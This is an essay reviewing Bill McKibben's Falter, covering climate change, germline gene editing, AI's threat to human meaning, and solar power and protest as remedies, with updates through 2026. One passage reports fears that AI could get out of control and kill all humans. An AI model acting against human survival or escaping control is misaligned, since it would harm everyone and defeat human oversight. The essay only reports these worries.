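# Bill McKibben's Falter (2019): climate change, technology and whether the human game ends

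## The book and its idea of a human game

*Falter: Has the Human Game Begun to Play Itself Out?* (2019) is a book by the American environmental writer Bill McKibben about two threats to human civilisation. He argues that climate change is making parts of the planet too hot, too dry or too wet to live on, and that artificial intelligence and genetic engineering threaten the sense that a human life has a point. McKibben calls what is at risk in both cases "the human game", and he proposes solar power and nonviolent protest to save it.

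McKibben made his name with *The End of Nature* (1989), which he describes as the first book on climate change for a wide audience. He argued there that humans, by altering the atmosphere, had altered every place on Earth and left no nature untouched. In *Enough* (2003), subtitled *Staying Human in an Engineered Age*, he turned to genetic engineering and related research, then at an early stage. With students at Middlebury College in Vermont, he also co-founded 350.org, a climate campaign named after 350 parts per million, the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air that the group regards as safe. *Falter* joins the subjects of the two earlier books. In Sierra's *Bill McKibben Talks About "Falter"*, an interview from the month after publication, he called it "a summing up after three decades" and said that *Enough* had started him thinking about the technological half of the book. In his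 view, CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise method of editing genes, had since turned a distant prospect into a present one.

### The parts of the book

*Falter* has an opening note, four parts and an epilogue. In the note McKibben warns that the book is bleak, in some ways bleaker than *The End of Nature*, but says he lives in a state of "engagement, not despair". Part One, "The Size of the Board", is about climate change. In Part Two, "Leverage", he asks why governments did so little about it, and blames the oil industry and an ideology of selfishness that he traces to the novelist Ayn Rand. Part Three, "The Name of the Game", covers artificial intelligence and the engineering of children. Part Four, "An Outside Chance", presents the two remedies.

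The epilogue, "Grounded", considers whether humans could escape to space. According to the New York Journal of Books review of *Falter*, McKibben argues that space travel is very hard on the human body and mind, and that colonies on the Moon or Mars are not feasible. If he is right, the human game can continue only on Earth. He travels to Florida for a space launch, and the night before it he watches a sea turtle come ashore to lay her eggs, on a coast where volunteers build cages over the nests to keep predators out.

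### What the game is

McKibben uses "the human game" to cover everything people do together. His first chapter, which Macmillan has put online with *An Opening Note on Hope*, lists examples ranging from commerce, politics and religion to dinner, cancer, sex and Instagram. Such a list conveys very little, so he picks the most boring example he can think of, the roof, and traces an asphalt shingle back to its origins.

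McKibben illustrates the human game with an asphalt roof shingle, which depends on the work of many people. Some drill the oil, lay pipelines and railways, mine limestone and sand, and raise the money for each step. Refineries heat the crude oil, and asphalt is the part that still has not boiled at 500 degrees Fahrenheit. At a factory in Oxford, North Carolina, the CertainTeed company mixes hot asphalt with crushed limestone, coats it onto fibreglass mat, cools the sheet with a mist of water and cuts it into shingles. Others carry the shingles to building stores, where a contractor buys them without worrying much about whether they will burn or blow off, in part because the American Society for Testing and Materials wrote a standard for them, D3462-87. McKibben then traces, more quickly, the work behind the music in his headphones, by a Dakar nightclub band that played Cuban rhythms brought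 to West Africa by sailors. *Unrigging the human game*, Kristel Clayville's (2019) review for the Christian Century, illustrates the idea with an orchestra concert, which needs woodcutters, instrument makers and generations of music teachers.

The shingle is a good example of the cooperation McKibben admires, but an awkward one, because it is an oil product and oil contributes to the damage he fears.

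McKibben told Sierra that he had considered calling all this "the human project" instead of a game. But a project has a goal, and he thinks human life as a whole has none beyond carrying on. In another 2019 interview, The Intercept's *Bill McKibben on How Climate Crises and New Technologies Will Change What ...*, he said that he did not mean the word "game" to suggest anything trivial. Players can be wholly absorbed in a game that serves no purpose outside itself, and they can play it well or badly. For McKibben, the game goes well when it gives its players more dignity, and the signs he names include enough calories, freedom from fear, clothes to wear and useful work.

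By those signs the game has been going rather well, and McKibben admits it. Extreme poverty is far rarer than it was, 85 per cent of adults can read, and women have fewer than two and a half children on average, down from more than five in 1970. The psychologist Steven Pinker sets out these facts in *Enlightenment Now*, a book McKibben is plainly arguing against. McKibben accepts that this progress has happened but denies that it proves anything about the future, because decades of gains can end in sudden disaster.

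McKibben expects disaster because of what he calls leverage, the outsized effect that human activity, and a few powerful people, can now have on the planet and the species. When Rome fell, the Maya and the Chinese did not notice. No Roman emperor could change the acidity of the oceans, but modern economies have done so within a few generations. Computing power adds to this reach. A small number of people make the decisions, including oil executives in Houston and technology owners in Silicon Valley and Shanghai. Earlier collapses left other places where people could carry on, but McKibben fears that a collapse now would leave none. Clayville compares the politics to a game of badminton in which most people want to keep the shuttlecock in the air, but some are playing to win and will smash it.

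At the end of the chapter, on page 17, McKibben draws two "logical imperatives", that people must keep the game going and that they must "keep it human". The first relates to climate change. The second is his reason for opposing advanced AI and germline engineering, which means changing the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change.

### Does the idea hold up?

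McKibben is careless about whether the game has rules. On page 10 he suggests that it has "rules, or at least an aesthetic". A few pages later he complains that life is wretched for many people because somebody has rigged the rules. Then on page 17 the game "has no rules and no end". John Foster, reviewing *Falter* for the Green House think tank, objects that a game without rules is a contradiction, because rules are part of what makes anything a game. He then offers a better version of the idea, using football as his example. Football needs a flattish pitch of a certain size that stays put for the length of the match, and players who don't carry automatic weapons. A match with guns might well produce a result, but it would not be football. Keeping the human game going likewise means looking after the pitch, and the game stays human only if the players keep to the rules, written or not, that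 define it.

The pitch half of the analogy is hard to fault. The rules half has a difficulty that Foster doesn't address, which is that humanity, unlike football, has no rulebook. Football's lawmakers have also changed the game a good deal, adding the penalty shoot-out fairly late, and everyone still calls it football. McKibben's definition doesn't help us decide which changes to human life resemble shoot-outs and which resemble guns. If the game comprises everything in human experience, including Instagram, then it would seem to include gene editing as soon as people practise it. His measure of dignity doesn't help either, because a person with edited genes can have enough food, clothes and freedom from fear. Useful work is the only item on his list that advanced technology obviously endangers, and that danger comes more from AI than from genetics.

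In a review of *Falter*, the ecological economist Herman Daly (2019) objects to a different word, "logical". He argues that keeping the present world going for as long as possible is an ethical judgement in favour of longevity, since nothing in logic rules out extinction, and evolution depends on it. This seems right, and McKibben nearly concedes it in the same chapter. He observes that people born later will not mourn what they never knew, that the sun will eventually destroy the Earth, and that such thoughts are "more philosophy than I can manage". He then says that for him and many others, losing the game would be the largest conceivable tragedy, which is a statement of what he values. The imperative is logical only in a conditional sense. Someone already playing a game whose only aim is to continue has a reason to keep it going, as a chess player has a reason to protect the king, but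 this does not give anyone a reason to start playing.

Daly also offers McKibben some help with the second imperative. He compares the human game to what C. S. Lewis, in *The Abolition of Man* (1944), called the Tao, the common morality that humanity has inherited and slowly developed. Lewis imagined a group of "Conditioners" with complete power to remake their subjects' minds, who might want to give people a better morality than the old one. If they judge "better" by the inherited morality, they are only developing it. If they abandon it, they have no standard by which anything is better, and can follow only their own desires. Humanity's supposed power over its own nature is therefore the power of some people over all who come after them. Daly thinks the argument has gained force now that the Conditioners might be geneticists.

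On this reading, staying human means making only changes that people can justify by the morality they already share. This test is clearer than McKibben's own but more permissive, because parents who edit an embryo to spare a child from disease are appealing to a very old value. It also assumes that people share one morality, which many philosophers would dispute.

The metaphor is still useful for distinguishing two ways of losing the human game. Climate change could ruin the place where people play, or technology could change the players until it was no longer the same game. Anyone can check the first loss against measurements, but the second depends on an argument about what is essential to being human, which the metaphor does not supply.

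### The shrinking board

The board is the liveable part of the planet, and McKibben does not count every environmental disaster as a threat to it. *It's Not Coming, It's Here*, an extract from Part One, starts at the tar sands of Alberta, where cannons fire day and night to scare birds away from poisonous ponds. The place is hideous, but the damage is local. Smog in Delhi has harmed the lungs of half the city's children, but smog can be cleared, as it has been in cities such as London and Los Angeles. He thinks only three physical threats are large enough to endanger civilisation as a whole: nuclear war, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and climate change. International agreements have so far contained the first two.

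The third comes from burning coal, oil and gas, which releases carbon dioxide that traps heat that would otherwise escape to space. In 200 years people have raised its concentration from 275 to 400 parts per million, and McKibben thought it was heading for 700. The extra heat speeds up evaporation, which makes dry places drier and brings heavier storms elsewhere. Hurricane Harvey dropped more than 54 inches of rain on parts of the Houston area in 2017, and McKibben cites a study finding that this was "as much as 40 percent" more than a similar storm would have brought before the warming. He can be loose with such figures when he speaks. In a radio interview, Fresh Air's *Climate Change Is 'Greatest Challenge Humans Have Ever Faced,' Author Says*, he turned this upper bound into "about 40 percent".

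McKibben told Fresh Air that the board shrinks in two ways. Rising seas and stronger storms take the coasts, and heat takes the continental interiors. Cities in the Middle East and South Asia have already recorded 129 degrees Fahrenheit (54°C), which a person can survive for a few hours in the shade. People have to stop working well before it gets that hot. McKibben said that heat and humidity had already cut the work a person can do outdoors in a day by about 10 per cent, and that the loss would reach about 30 per cent by mid-century. The effect is well established. Nelson and colleagues (2024), writing on farm labour, say that physical work capacity begins to fall measurably at only about 20°C. The shrinking is therefore gradual, and shows up more as shorter, less productive working days than as places where nobody can live.

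His evidence from the oceans is more mixed. He told The Intercept that they have become 30 per cent more acidic, which is a measured change. The book's most alarming claim is about a possible future. In an extract published in Rolling Stone, McKibben (2019) reports a 2015 study that found the oceans might become hot enough by 2100 to stop phytoplankton from producing oxygen. He credits these drifting microscopic organisms with two-thirds of the Earth's oxygen, and mass death of animals and humans would probably follow. Alan Weisman (2019), in his New York Review of Books essay *Burning Down the House*, repeats the finding as "immensely bad" news and, unlike McKibben, correctly names the journal as the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biology*. But the claim rests on a single paper about an extreme outcome that might occur if warming went far enough, so it deserves less weight than the acidity figure.

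One of the book's more telling details, according to Foster, is the evidence that rising carbon dioxide lowers the protein content of plants. Harvard Magazine reports a projection that by 2050 this effect alone will put 148 million more people at risk of protein deficiency, over a third of them in India, on top of some 660 million already affected. Though large, the increase equals only 1.6 per cent of the projected world population. Because the gas itself causes the harm, rather than the heat, the harm would grow with the concentration even if temperatures rose less than expected.

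The outlook depends on how far the warming goes. When *Falter* came out, the world had warmed by about 1°C since pre-industrial times. McKibben told The Intercept that it was on course for 3 or 4 degrees, at which "we simply won't have a civilization like we do now". Weisman gave the same range that summer. McKibben is more guarded in the book. In the extract from Part One, he writes that climate change "may not be quite game-ending", though it will utterly change the board.

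Measured warming has since risen, and the World Meteorological Organization put 2024 at about 1.55°C above the late nineteenth-century average. The 1.5°C limit that governments set in Paris in 2015 refers to averages over decades, so a single year above 1.5°C does not breach it. McKibben noted in 2019 that a breach might happen by 2030. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) called it "imminent and unavoidable", as Carbon Brief reported in *UNEP: Opportunity has 'been lost' to meet 1.5C warming limit without 'overshoot'* (2026). In the best case UNEP now considers, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century and then falls.

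By contrast, the warming projections for 2100 have fallen. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) gave lower figures than the previous edition, and the Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reported the figures from the latest edition.

| Year of UNEP report | Warming by 2100 on current policies | Warming by 2100 if countries keep their pledges |
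|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

So warming is no longer expected to reach McKibben's range of 3 to 4°C, but the projection under current policies is only 0.2 degrees below that range and was within it two years earlier. UNEP also attributed 0.1 degrees of the 2025 drop to changes in method, and expected the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement to cancel another 0.1.

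There has still been progress. Global emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief. According to UNEP's own summary, which the blog Desdemona Despair reposted as *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), solar and wind power have outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts since the Paris Agreement, and fossil fuels have grown more slowly than forecasters expected ten years ago. But emissions in 2025 still came to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about the same as the year before. The world would have to cut them by 45 per cent by 2035 to follow UNEP's best case, but the latest national pledges, carried out in full, would cut them by 11 to 15 per cent.

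## Why McKibben fears gene editing and AI even if they work

McKibben thinks gene editing and AI could spoil human life even if every edited child were healthy and every machine did exactly what its makers wanted. He fears that people would lose the sense that their feelings and efforts are their own and have a point. He admits that this argument from meaning is harder to describe than the practical dangers.

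### The line he draws on genes

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR to protect them from HIV. In Democracy Now!'s *Climate Change, Artificial Intelligence & Genetic Engineering Threaten to Destroy Humanity* (2019), an interview about *Falter*, McKibben called this an absurd use of the technology, since people have plenty of other ways to avoid HIV. He worried more about what would follow, because he expected scientists to move on from changes that seem benign to altering intelligence and mood. He pointed out that James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had openly favoured improving children.

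McKibben does not object to all genetic medicine. He told The Intercept that he sees no problem with somatic gene therapy, which treats a disease in an existing person without passing the change on to their children. Parents at risk of handing down an inherited disease can already use embryo screening. A clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation, tests them and implants a healthy one. In the Scientific American interview *Environmental Thinker Bill McKibben Sounds Warning on Technology*, he argued that this leaves germline engineering with little to offer except the improvement of children, at an "enormous" loss of meaning. At a webinar transcribed in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Climate Crisis, Designer Babies and Pandemics* (2020), he called the germline a "fairly obvious line in the sand". Climate campaigners lacked such a line for years because they did not know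 how much carbon dioxide was too much.

The line between screening embryos and editing them is less clear than McKibben makes it. If both parents have the same recessive disease, all their embryos will normally have it too, so screening cannot help them, though such couples are rare. Screening is also no longer limited to disease. By 2025 American companies were selling tests that rank embryos by predicted intelligence. The predictions are weak, but parents who buy the tests are attempting what McKibben said screening could not do, and most of his case against designing children would apply to them too.

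### Obsolete children, borrowed moods and inherited privilege

McKibben's favourite example is about two siblings. A couple spend $5,000 at a clinic on genetic upgrades for their first child. When they return five years later for a second, the technology has improved and the same money buys twice as much. The first child is now outdated, like an old iPhone. If that pace held, $5,000 would buy four times as much after ten years and sixteen times as much after twenty, by which time the first child might be a parent and far behind the next generation too.

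McKibben also discusses Stonehenge, in a passage of *Falter* quoted in Front Porch Republic's review, *The Wonderfully (if Perhaps Insufficiently) Radical Bill McKibben*. He thinks it still moves people because its builders had much the same genes as we do and processed dopamine, a chemical involved in mood, in the same way. They were more like us than our modified grandchildren would be. Designed people would lose that link with the past, and they would have no secure link with the future because their own descendants would make them outdated.

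McKibben's argument depends on the upgrades working and improving each time. Stuart Newman, a cell biologist on the same webinar panel, doubts that they would, because one gene can act differently in two people. If Newman is right, clinics will injure children rather than make them obsolete, which is an excellent reason to stop but a different one from McKibben's.

Even if the upgrades work, the comparison with phones is less convincing within the family than outside it. A phone becomes obsolete because its owner wants it only for what it does, and replaces it when something else does it better. Parents don't generally see their children that way, even when a younger child is cleverer than an older one. McKibben could answer that paying for traits would teach parents to think like customers. Perhaps it would, but nobody has the evidence to settle it. Employers, however, do value people for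 what they can do, and someone born twenty years too early for the good upgrades might have real trouble finding work.

McKibben begins his argument about authorship in *Falter* with an adolescent whose parents had her engineered to be sunny and optimistic. One day she notices that she is happy, but she can't know whether something good has happened, she is falling in love, or it is just her "spec", the mood her body was built to produce. McKibben writes that the randomness of our genes gives each of us "a certain mental freedom from determinism", which we lose once we understand ourselves to be products.

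An adolescent with ordinary genes can't know either, though. Temperament is partly inherited, and genes that arrive by chance shape a person just as much as genes that somebody picked. The difference is that someone would have chosen the edited genes. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had already worried that people who knew another person had programmed them would no longer feel like that person's equal. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, answered Habermas in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005). He argued that a girl whose parents chose her genes has as much choice about her life as one whose genes came by chance, and more if the changes made her healthier or more capable. He also recalled that people in the 1970s had wrongly predicted that children conceived by in vitro fertilisation would suffer badly on learning that they came from a test tube.

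Bostrom's answer works well for health and intelligence, since a cleverer child is better able to reject her parents' plans. It works much less well for mood, the trait McKibben picked. People use their moods to judge how their lives are going, so parents who set a child's contentment in advance also interfere with how she might come to object.

McKibben also told The Intercept that these technologies would take existing economic inequality and "encode it in our genes". He cited Lee Silver, a Princeton professor who supports genetic modification and foresees two classes of people, the "GenRich" and the "naturals". McKibben said this outcome is so obvious that no one bothers to argue otherwise, but Bostrom had argued against a two-class split fourteen years earlier. Bostrom expected a continuum of people with different modifications, overlapping with the unmodified, though he accepted that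 inequity and discrimination could become serious problems.

Governments could narrow the gap by offering enhancement through public health care, a remedy that Bostrom and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord consider in *The Reversal Test* (2006). They also point out that elites learned to read long before everyone else, and few people think it would have been better if nobody had. A free public programme would resolve most of the complaint about inequality but would not address the authorship argument. It would also strengthen the obsolescence argument, because everybody's children would then go out of date. McKibben seems to see this, since he told Scientific American that inequality and health risks are powerful reasons against germline engineering, but that neither is the deepest one.

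At the 2020 webinar he took some comfort that no industry yet made money from editing embryos, so no one had a fortune to defend. A small industry has since begun to form. In 2025 two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced plans to develop embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. That November, the Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had raised $30 million and that its backers included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

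Since 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. British law forbids such pregnancies, and China made them a crime in 2021. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy and two allied bodies called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable gene editing, chiefly because they think nobody can yet do it safely. McKibben would welcome the moratorium, but if editing became safe, the main reason for it would disappear and opponents would need an argument like his.

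### Is it only a bias towards people as they are?

Bostrom names McKibben as one of the "bioconservatives", writers who oppose using technology to modify human nature, often on the ground that it would destroy human dignity. Dignity can mean a moral status that entitles someone to respect, or personal excellence, and Bostrom sees no reason why enhanced people should lack either. Western societies have extended full moral status to women, non-white people and men without property without taking it from anyone else. A hunter-gatherer might already consider a modern city-dweller "posthuman" because of her telephone, literacy and long life expectancy.

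This is a good reply to anyone who thinks altered people would be lesser beings. McKibben's main fear, though, is that they would find it harder to make sense of their own lives. The test that Bostrom published with Ord a year later challenges his argument more strongly.

Bostrom and Ord begin with evidence that people favour whatever they already have. In one study, researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group had much more reliable service than the other. About 60 per cent of each group chose the combination they already had, and fewer than 6 per cent chose what the other group was used to. It is unlikely that both groups happened to have the service that suited them best.

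The reversal test looks for the same bias in ethics. Suppose the good of society depends partly on average intelligence, and write G(x) for how well things go when average intelligence is x. Many people think that raising it would make things worse, and nearly all of them also think that lowering it would make things worse. If today's level is t, they believe that for a small change d:

G(t + d) < G(t) and G(t − d) < G(t)

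In other words, today's level sits exactly on a peak. Most points on a curve are not peaks, so it would be quite a coincidence if humans had ended up on one. Bostrom and Ord therefore ask for an explanation, and suspect status quo bias if nobody offers one. Sometimes there is a good explanation. For example, making everybody four inches taller would mean replacing clothes, vehicles and buildings for no obvious benefit, so it makes sense to leave height alone.

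McKibben told the webinar that genetic engineering tries to solve the problem of people not being good enough, which he said isn't a problem because "People are good enough." This argument looks easy to criticize. He presumably wouldn't want people to be slightly less intelligent or slightly gloomier, so he needs to explain why the present level of intelligence or cheerfulness is the best one. Calling people "good enough" doesn't explain that, since something can be good enough and still leave room for improvement.

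McKibben could reply that he objects only to the parents setting the girl's mood, and that he would be delighted if she were sunny by luck or because she had kind friends. The test should then be applied to parental control, a case Bostrom and Ord also discuss. They ask whether it would be good if parents had less influence over their children's traits than they have now. The philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks people should be "open to the unbidden", seems to believe it would, and Bostrom and Ord concede that his view may pass the test. McKibben could give the same answer, but he would then have to explain why he is so relaxed about embryo screening, which gives parents more control than leaving traits to chance. The natural explanation is that screening prevents disease, but some germline edits would do that too.

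The test is less of a problem for the sibling example, where the relevant quantity is how far parents deliberately redesign their children's genes. Most families do almost none of this, so it could hardly be reduced. Clarke (2016) argues more generally that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlooked a way for defenders of the status quo to satisfy it.

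Bostrom and Ord have a second version, the double reversal test, which is harder to answer. In it, a chemical gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Scientists offer a safe somatic gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to make up for the damage, and everyone takes it. Years later the chemical starts to disappear. If people do nothing, they will become cleverer than they were before the accident. They obviously shouldn't poison the water to stay as they are, but then it is hard to see why the same gain would have been bad without the accident.

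McKibben accepts somatic gene therapy for disease, so he would presumably accept the treatment, and he surely would not poison the water. In two steps, he would have agreed to a population more intelligent than today's. He can still reply that these were existing people treating their own injury, so the story does not justify parents designing a child who cannot be consulted.

A more direct defence is to admit the bias but deny that it is irrational. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel argues that it can be rational to prefer valuable things that already exist. Most people would not swap an old friend for a slightly better one. This argument suits McKibben, who has written that he works on climate change because he loves the world he was born into. In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) examined a similar defence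 based on the work of the philosopher G. A. Cohen. They found that it provides no general objection to enhancement and even some support for enhancements that preserve what is valuable in people, though they allowed that it might restrict how people pursue enhancement. McKibben's examples support a similarly limited conclusion, since they give parents a strong reason not to engineer a child's moods but hardly any reason to leave a fatal disease in place.

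### AI and the point of doing things

In 2019 McKibben told The Intercept that fears of machines getting out of hand "may or may not be real", but that the assault on human meaning and purpose worried him more. Even if AI worked as intended, he told Scientific American, it would supplant human beings "as the measure of meaning in the world". He couldn't see what people needed so badly that it justified the risk. He didn't think climate change justified it either, because human brains had already produced good solar panels, wind turbines and batteries.

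But McKibben also told Democracy Now! that humans are funny, kind and capable of great love, and that machines never will be. If so, it is unclear how machines could replace people as the measure of anything important.

By the autumn of 2026 McKibben was putting the danger of mass death first. In *The Two Horsemen, Riding in Formation* (2026), a newsletter post of 15 September, he wrote that AI "might kill us all". He described how a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from the AI company Anthropic over fears that things were getting out of control, and how a senior scientist there had then put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. AI leaders had just expressed support for slowing down. McKibben said nothing comparable had happened in forty years of the climate fight, and he urged Democrats to take advantage of this.

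Three weeks later, in *A human environmentalism* (2026), he listed pollution, lost jobs and the possible deaths of billions as "pretty good reasons to pull the plug" before turning to the loss of meaning. He compared that loss with the one he had described in *The End of Nature*. For him, the main reason to fight climate change is the havoc it causes, and the end of wild nature is "a sadness beneath the fear". He feels the same about AI. The argument from meaning, which came first in 2019, is now secondary. The change is sensible, since people have to be alive to find their lives meaningful, and the warnings now come from inside the AI companies.

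McKibben's new example is deliberately trivial. Chatbots had been producing imitation New Yorker cartoons with real cartoonists' signatures. One of the magazine's cartoonists called this an attempt to deal "a death blow to labor". McKibben, who used to work at the magazine, agreed but was sadder that a small and delightful corner of human activity was passing to machines. Software also keeps offering to write his letters. He writes that accepting would let him send more, but that "the point is the doing."

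He finds the same complaint in mathematics. On 11 September 2026, Tao published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, signed by him and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in the subject. The medallists state that AI can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics. A week earlier, AI had solved one of the biggest, as Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*.

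The medallists argue that a famous problem used to test understanding, because nobody could solve it without new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook. Supervisors likewise give students problems mainly to develop their skills. The medallists fear that if AI companies treat problems as a benchmark and rush to announce solutions, mathematics will gain many true statements but lose the process through which people came to understand them. They also complain that hurried announcements fail to credit earlier work.

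McKibben overstates the declaration when he describes it as a protest against using AI to solve mathematical problems. The medallists object to the race and the way companies run it. They also write that AI could enhance and accelerate "genuine mathematical study", and that the outcome depends largely on who controls it. They would have less to object to if AI systems became good at explaining their proofs and mathematicians had time to absorb them, but McKibben would object just as much, because he cares who does the work.

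Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks even the milder complaint "will not age well". In a reply published in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that mathematicians have changed their idea of understanding before. They came to accept computer-assisted proofs, and the classification of finite simple groups, roughly a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Nguyen doesn't see it as a defect that a community may have to work out what an AI proof means. He is right about the history, but the people who wrote those thousands of pages learned a lot by writing them, and the medallists are afraid of losing that learning.

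Chess is a difficult case for McKibben. Computers have played it better than any human for decades, and people still play it with enthusiasm. By his own account the human game has no goal beyond being continued and played well, so a machine that reaches the result sooner shouldn't spoil it, any more than a motorcycle spoils a marathon. AI does threaten work that people do partly for the result, and McKibben's case against AI is strongest there. If magazines used AI to make their cartoons, a cartoonist could still draw for pleasure but could lose the income, and it matters to most people that somebody needs what they make.

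Some experiments suggest that AI help can make people less interested in their work. Wu and colleagues (2025) ran four online experiments with more than 3,500 people for *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*. Participants did office tasks, such as writing an email or a performance review, either alone or with a chatbot, and then moved on to another task. The chatbot improved the writing. But when people who had used it went on to work alone, their interest in the work for its own sake fell by about 11 per cent on average, and their boredom rose by about 20 per cent. The tasks were short and nobody had chosen them as a vocation, so the drop may be no more than the letdown of losing a handy tool. Still, the effect was in the direction McKibben predicted, and it appeared when the AI was working as intended.

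He does not conclude that people should give up all such tools. *We Need a Human Environmentalism to Fight AI's Assault on Meaning* (2026), a reprint of the October post, summarizes his position as being that technology must either serve humanity or be shut away, "if that is still possible".

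## Solar power and nonviolent resistance as the way out

*Falter* ends by proposing two remedies, solar panels and nonviolent resistance, meaning organised protest, boycott, divestment and civil disobedience without physical force. McKibben calls both of them technologies. The term can apply to protest because people had to invent its methods, and others can copy and improve them. Weisman reports that McKibben ranks nonviolence among "the signal inventions of our time".

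McKibben writes that solar energy and nonviolence are technologies "less of expansion than of repair" (p. 226, quoted in Front Porch Republic). Coal, AI and gene editing all add to what humans can do to the world and to each other. He thinks humans are already powerful enough and should now make sure their power is "shared and controlled".

Oil and gas lie in a limited number of places, and McKibben argues in Inside Climate News' *One Big, Shining Beacon for Climate Hope* that whoever controls those places, from John D. Rockefeller to Vladimir Putin, ends up with far too much wealth and influence. Solar panels spread power more widely because the sun shines everywhere, and most strongly in the tropics, where many of the poorest countries are. Protest also spreads power, because it depends more on how many people take part than on money or weapons.

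McKibben also hopes that solar panels and nonviolence will make the world smaller in scale. On pages 231 to 233 he argues that large companies and large nations have reached the point where size "hinders as much as it helps", since it leaves fewer ways to play the human game. He thinks both push "at least a little" towards local communities, though he admits that people will have to fight for control of their own energy supply.

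This preference partly conflicts with the remedy. Panels became cheap because Chinese companies make them in enormous factories, and a village that owns its panels still has to buy them from outside manufacturers. Local control can also slow the spread of solar power. Public Seminar (2026), reviewing McKibben's later book *Here Comes the Sun*, points out that affluent people who worry about the climate have been among the loudest opponents of solar projects in Vermont and New Mexico, because they don't want to look at them.

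### Cheap panels

McKibben told Scientific American in 2019 that the price of a solar panel had dropped 90 per cent in ten years. If the price fell by the same fraction r every year, then:

(1 − r)^10 = 0.1, so 1 − r = 0.1^(1/10) ≈ 0.79

That is a fall of about 21 per cent a year, which halves the price every three years. He added that solar and wind were already the cheapest energy in most of the world. McKibben later became more cautious about the date, writing in *Solar Energy Is Not Just Good For The Earth—It's Practical*, an extract from *Here Comes the Sun*, that solar became cheaper than fossil fuel "sometime in the early part of the 2020s".

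For *Falter*, McKibben visited places the electricity grid had never reached. In rural Ghana and Ivory Coast, according to Weisman, he found people using cheap solar panels to light villages, run hospitals and start businesses. A coal or gas plant needs an expensive network of wires, and customers who can pay for it. Mobile phones had already let much of Africa do without landlines, and McKibben thinks solar could let it do without the grid. For the United States, he cites a projection that by 2050 solar could supply two-thirds of the country's energy, with wind and hydroelectric dams supplying the rest, and create 36 million jobs. The projection describes what is possible, and the country is still very far from it. In 2025 solar produced less than a tenth of American electricity, and electricity is only part of the energy Americans use.

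### Does solar replace fossil fuel or add to it?

The journalist David Wallace-Wells made the main objection in *The Uninhabitable Earth*, published the same year as *Falter*. He argued that solar power was supporting fossil fuel use rather than "eating away" at it. People were using the new energy on top of the old, so both the economy and emissions grew. Weisman notes that the world was then burning 80 per cent more coal than in 2000, although the cost of solar energy had fallen by 80 per cent.

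Wallace-Wells has mostly been right about the totals in the years since. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of ...* reports that wind and solar grew fivefold in the decade to 2025, but coal also grew by 6 per cent, oil by 9 per cent and gas by 21 per cent.

This has begun to change in electricity generation. According to the *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), from the energy think tank Ember, solar generation rose by 636 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 30 per cent, in 2025, enough to meet three-quarters of the growth in demand. All low-carbon sources together added 887 TWh while demand grew by 849 TWh, so fossil generation fell by 38 TWh, or 0.2 per cent.

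The drop is tiny, but fossil generation had previously fallen only in exceptional years, such as 2020, during the pandemic. Lempriere (2026) reports in *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for 'first time ever'* that Ember considers this the first fall caused by a structural shift to clean power rather than by a crisis. Ember is probably right, though the weather makes this a little hard to judge. An early, strong monsoon reduced the need for coal power in India, where fossil generation fell by 52 TWh, more than the net global fall. But drought also cut Europe's hydroelectric output by 75 TWh, and fossil plants made up much of the loss.

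Electricity is only part of energy use, however. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) found that total demand rose for oil, gas and coal alike in 2025. Solar met more than a quarter of the growth in energy demand, more than any other source, but carbon dioxide emissions from energy still rose by 0.4 per cent to a record 38.4 billion tonnes.

The IEA also estimates that the panels installed since 2019 now prevent 1.5 billion tonnes of emissions a year. Emissions can still be at a record high, because the estimate is relative to a world that uses the same amount of energy but gets more of it from fossil fuels. Wallace-Wells could object that if cheap solar encourages people to use more energy, some of its output isn't replacing fossil fuels and the true saving is smaller. It is hard to believe that the saving is zero, though. Chinese power stations burned less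 coal in 2025 even as China used more electricity, which is hard to explain if solar only adds to the energy supply.

*Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (Global Carbon Project, 2026) projects that emissions will fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, but partly because the war with Iran disrupted oil supplies, and coal emissions are still expected to rise. *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (Enerdata, 2026) gives a possible range from a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 0.6 per cent. The researchers conclude that clean energy is not yet growing fast enough for a lasting decline. The IEA is slightly more hopeful. *IEA* (Evans, 2026), an article on the agency's latest World Energy Outlook, reports that emissions might have peaked in 2025 and that renewables could become the largest source of energy in the early 2040s.

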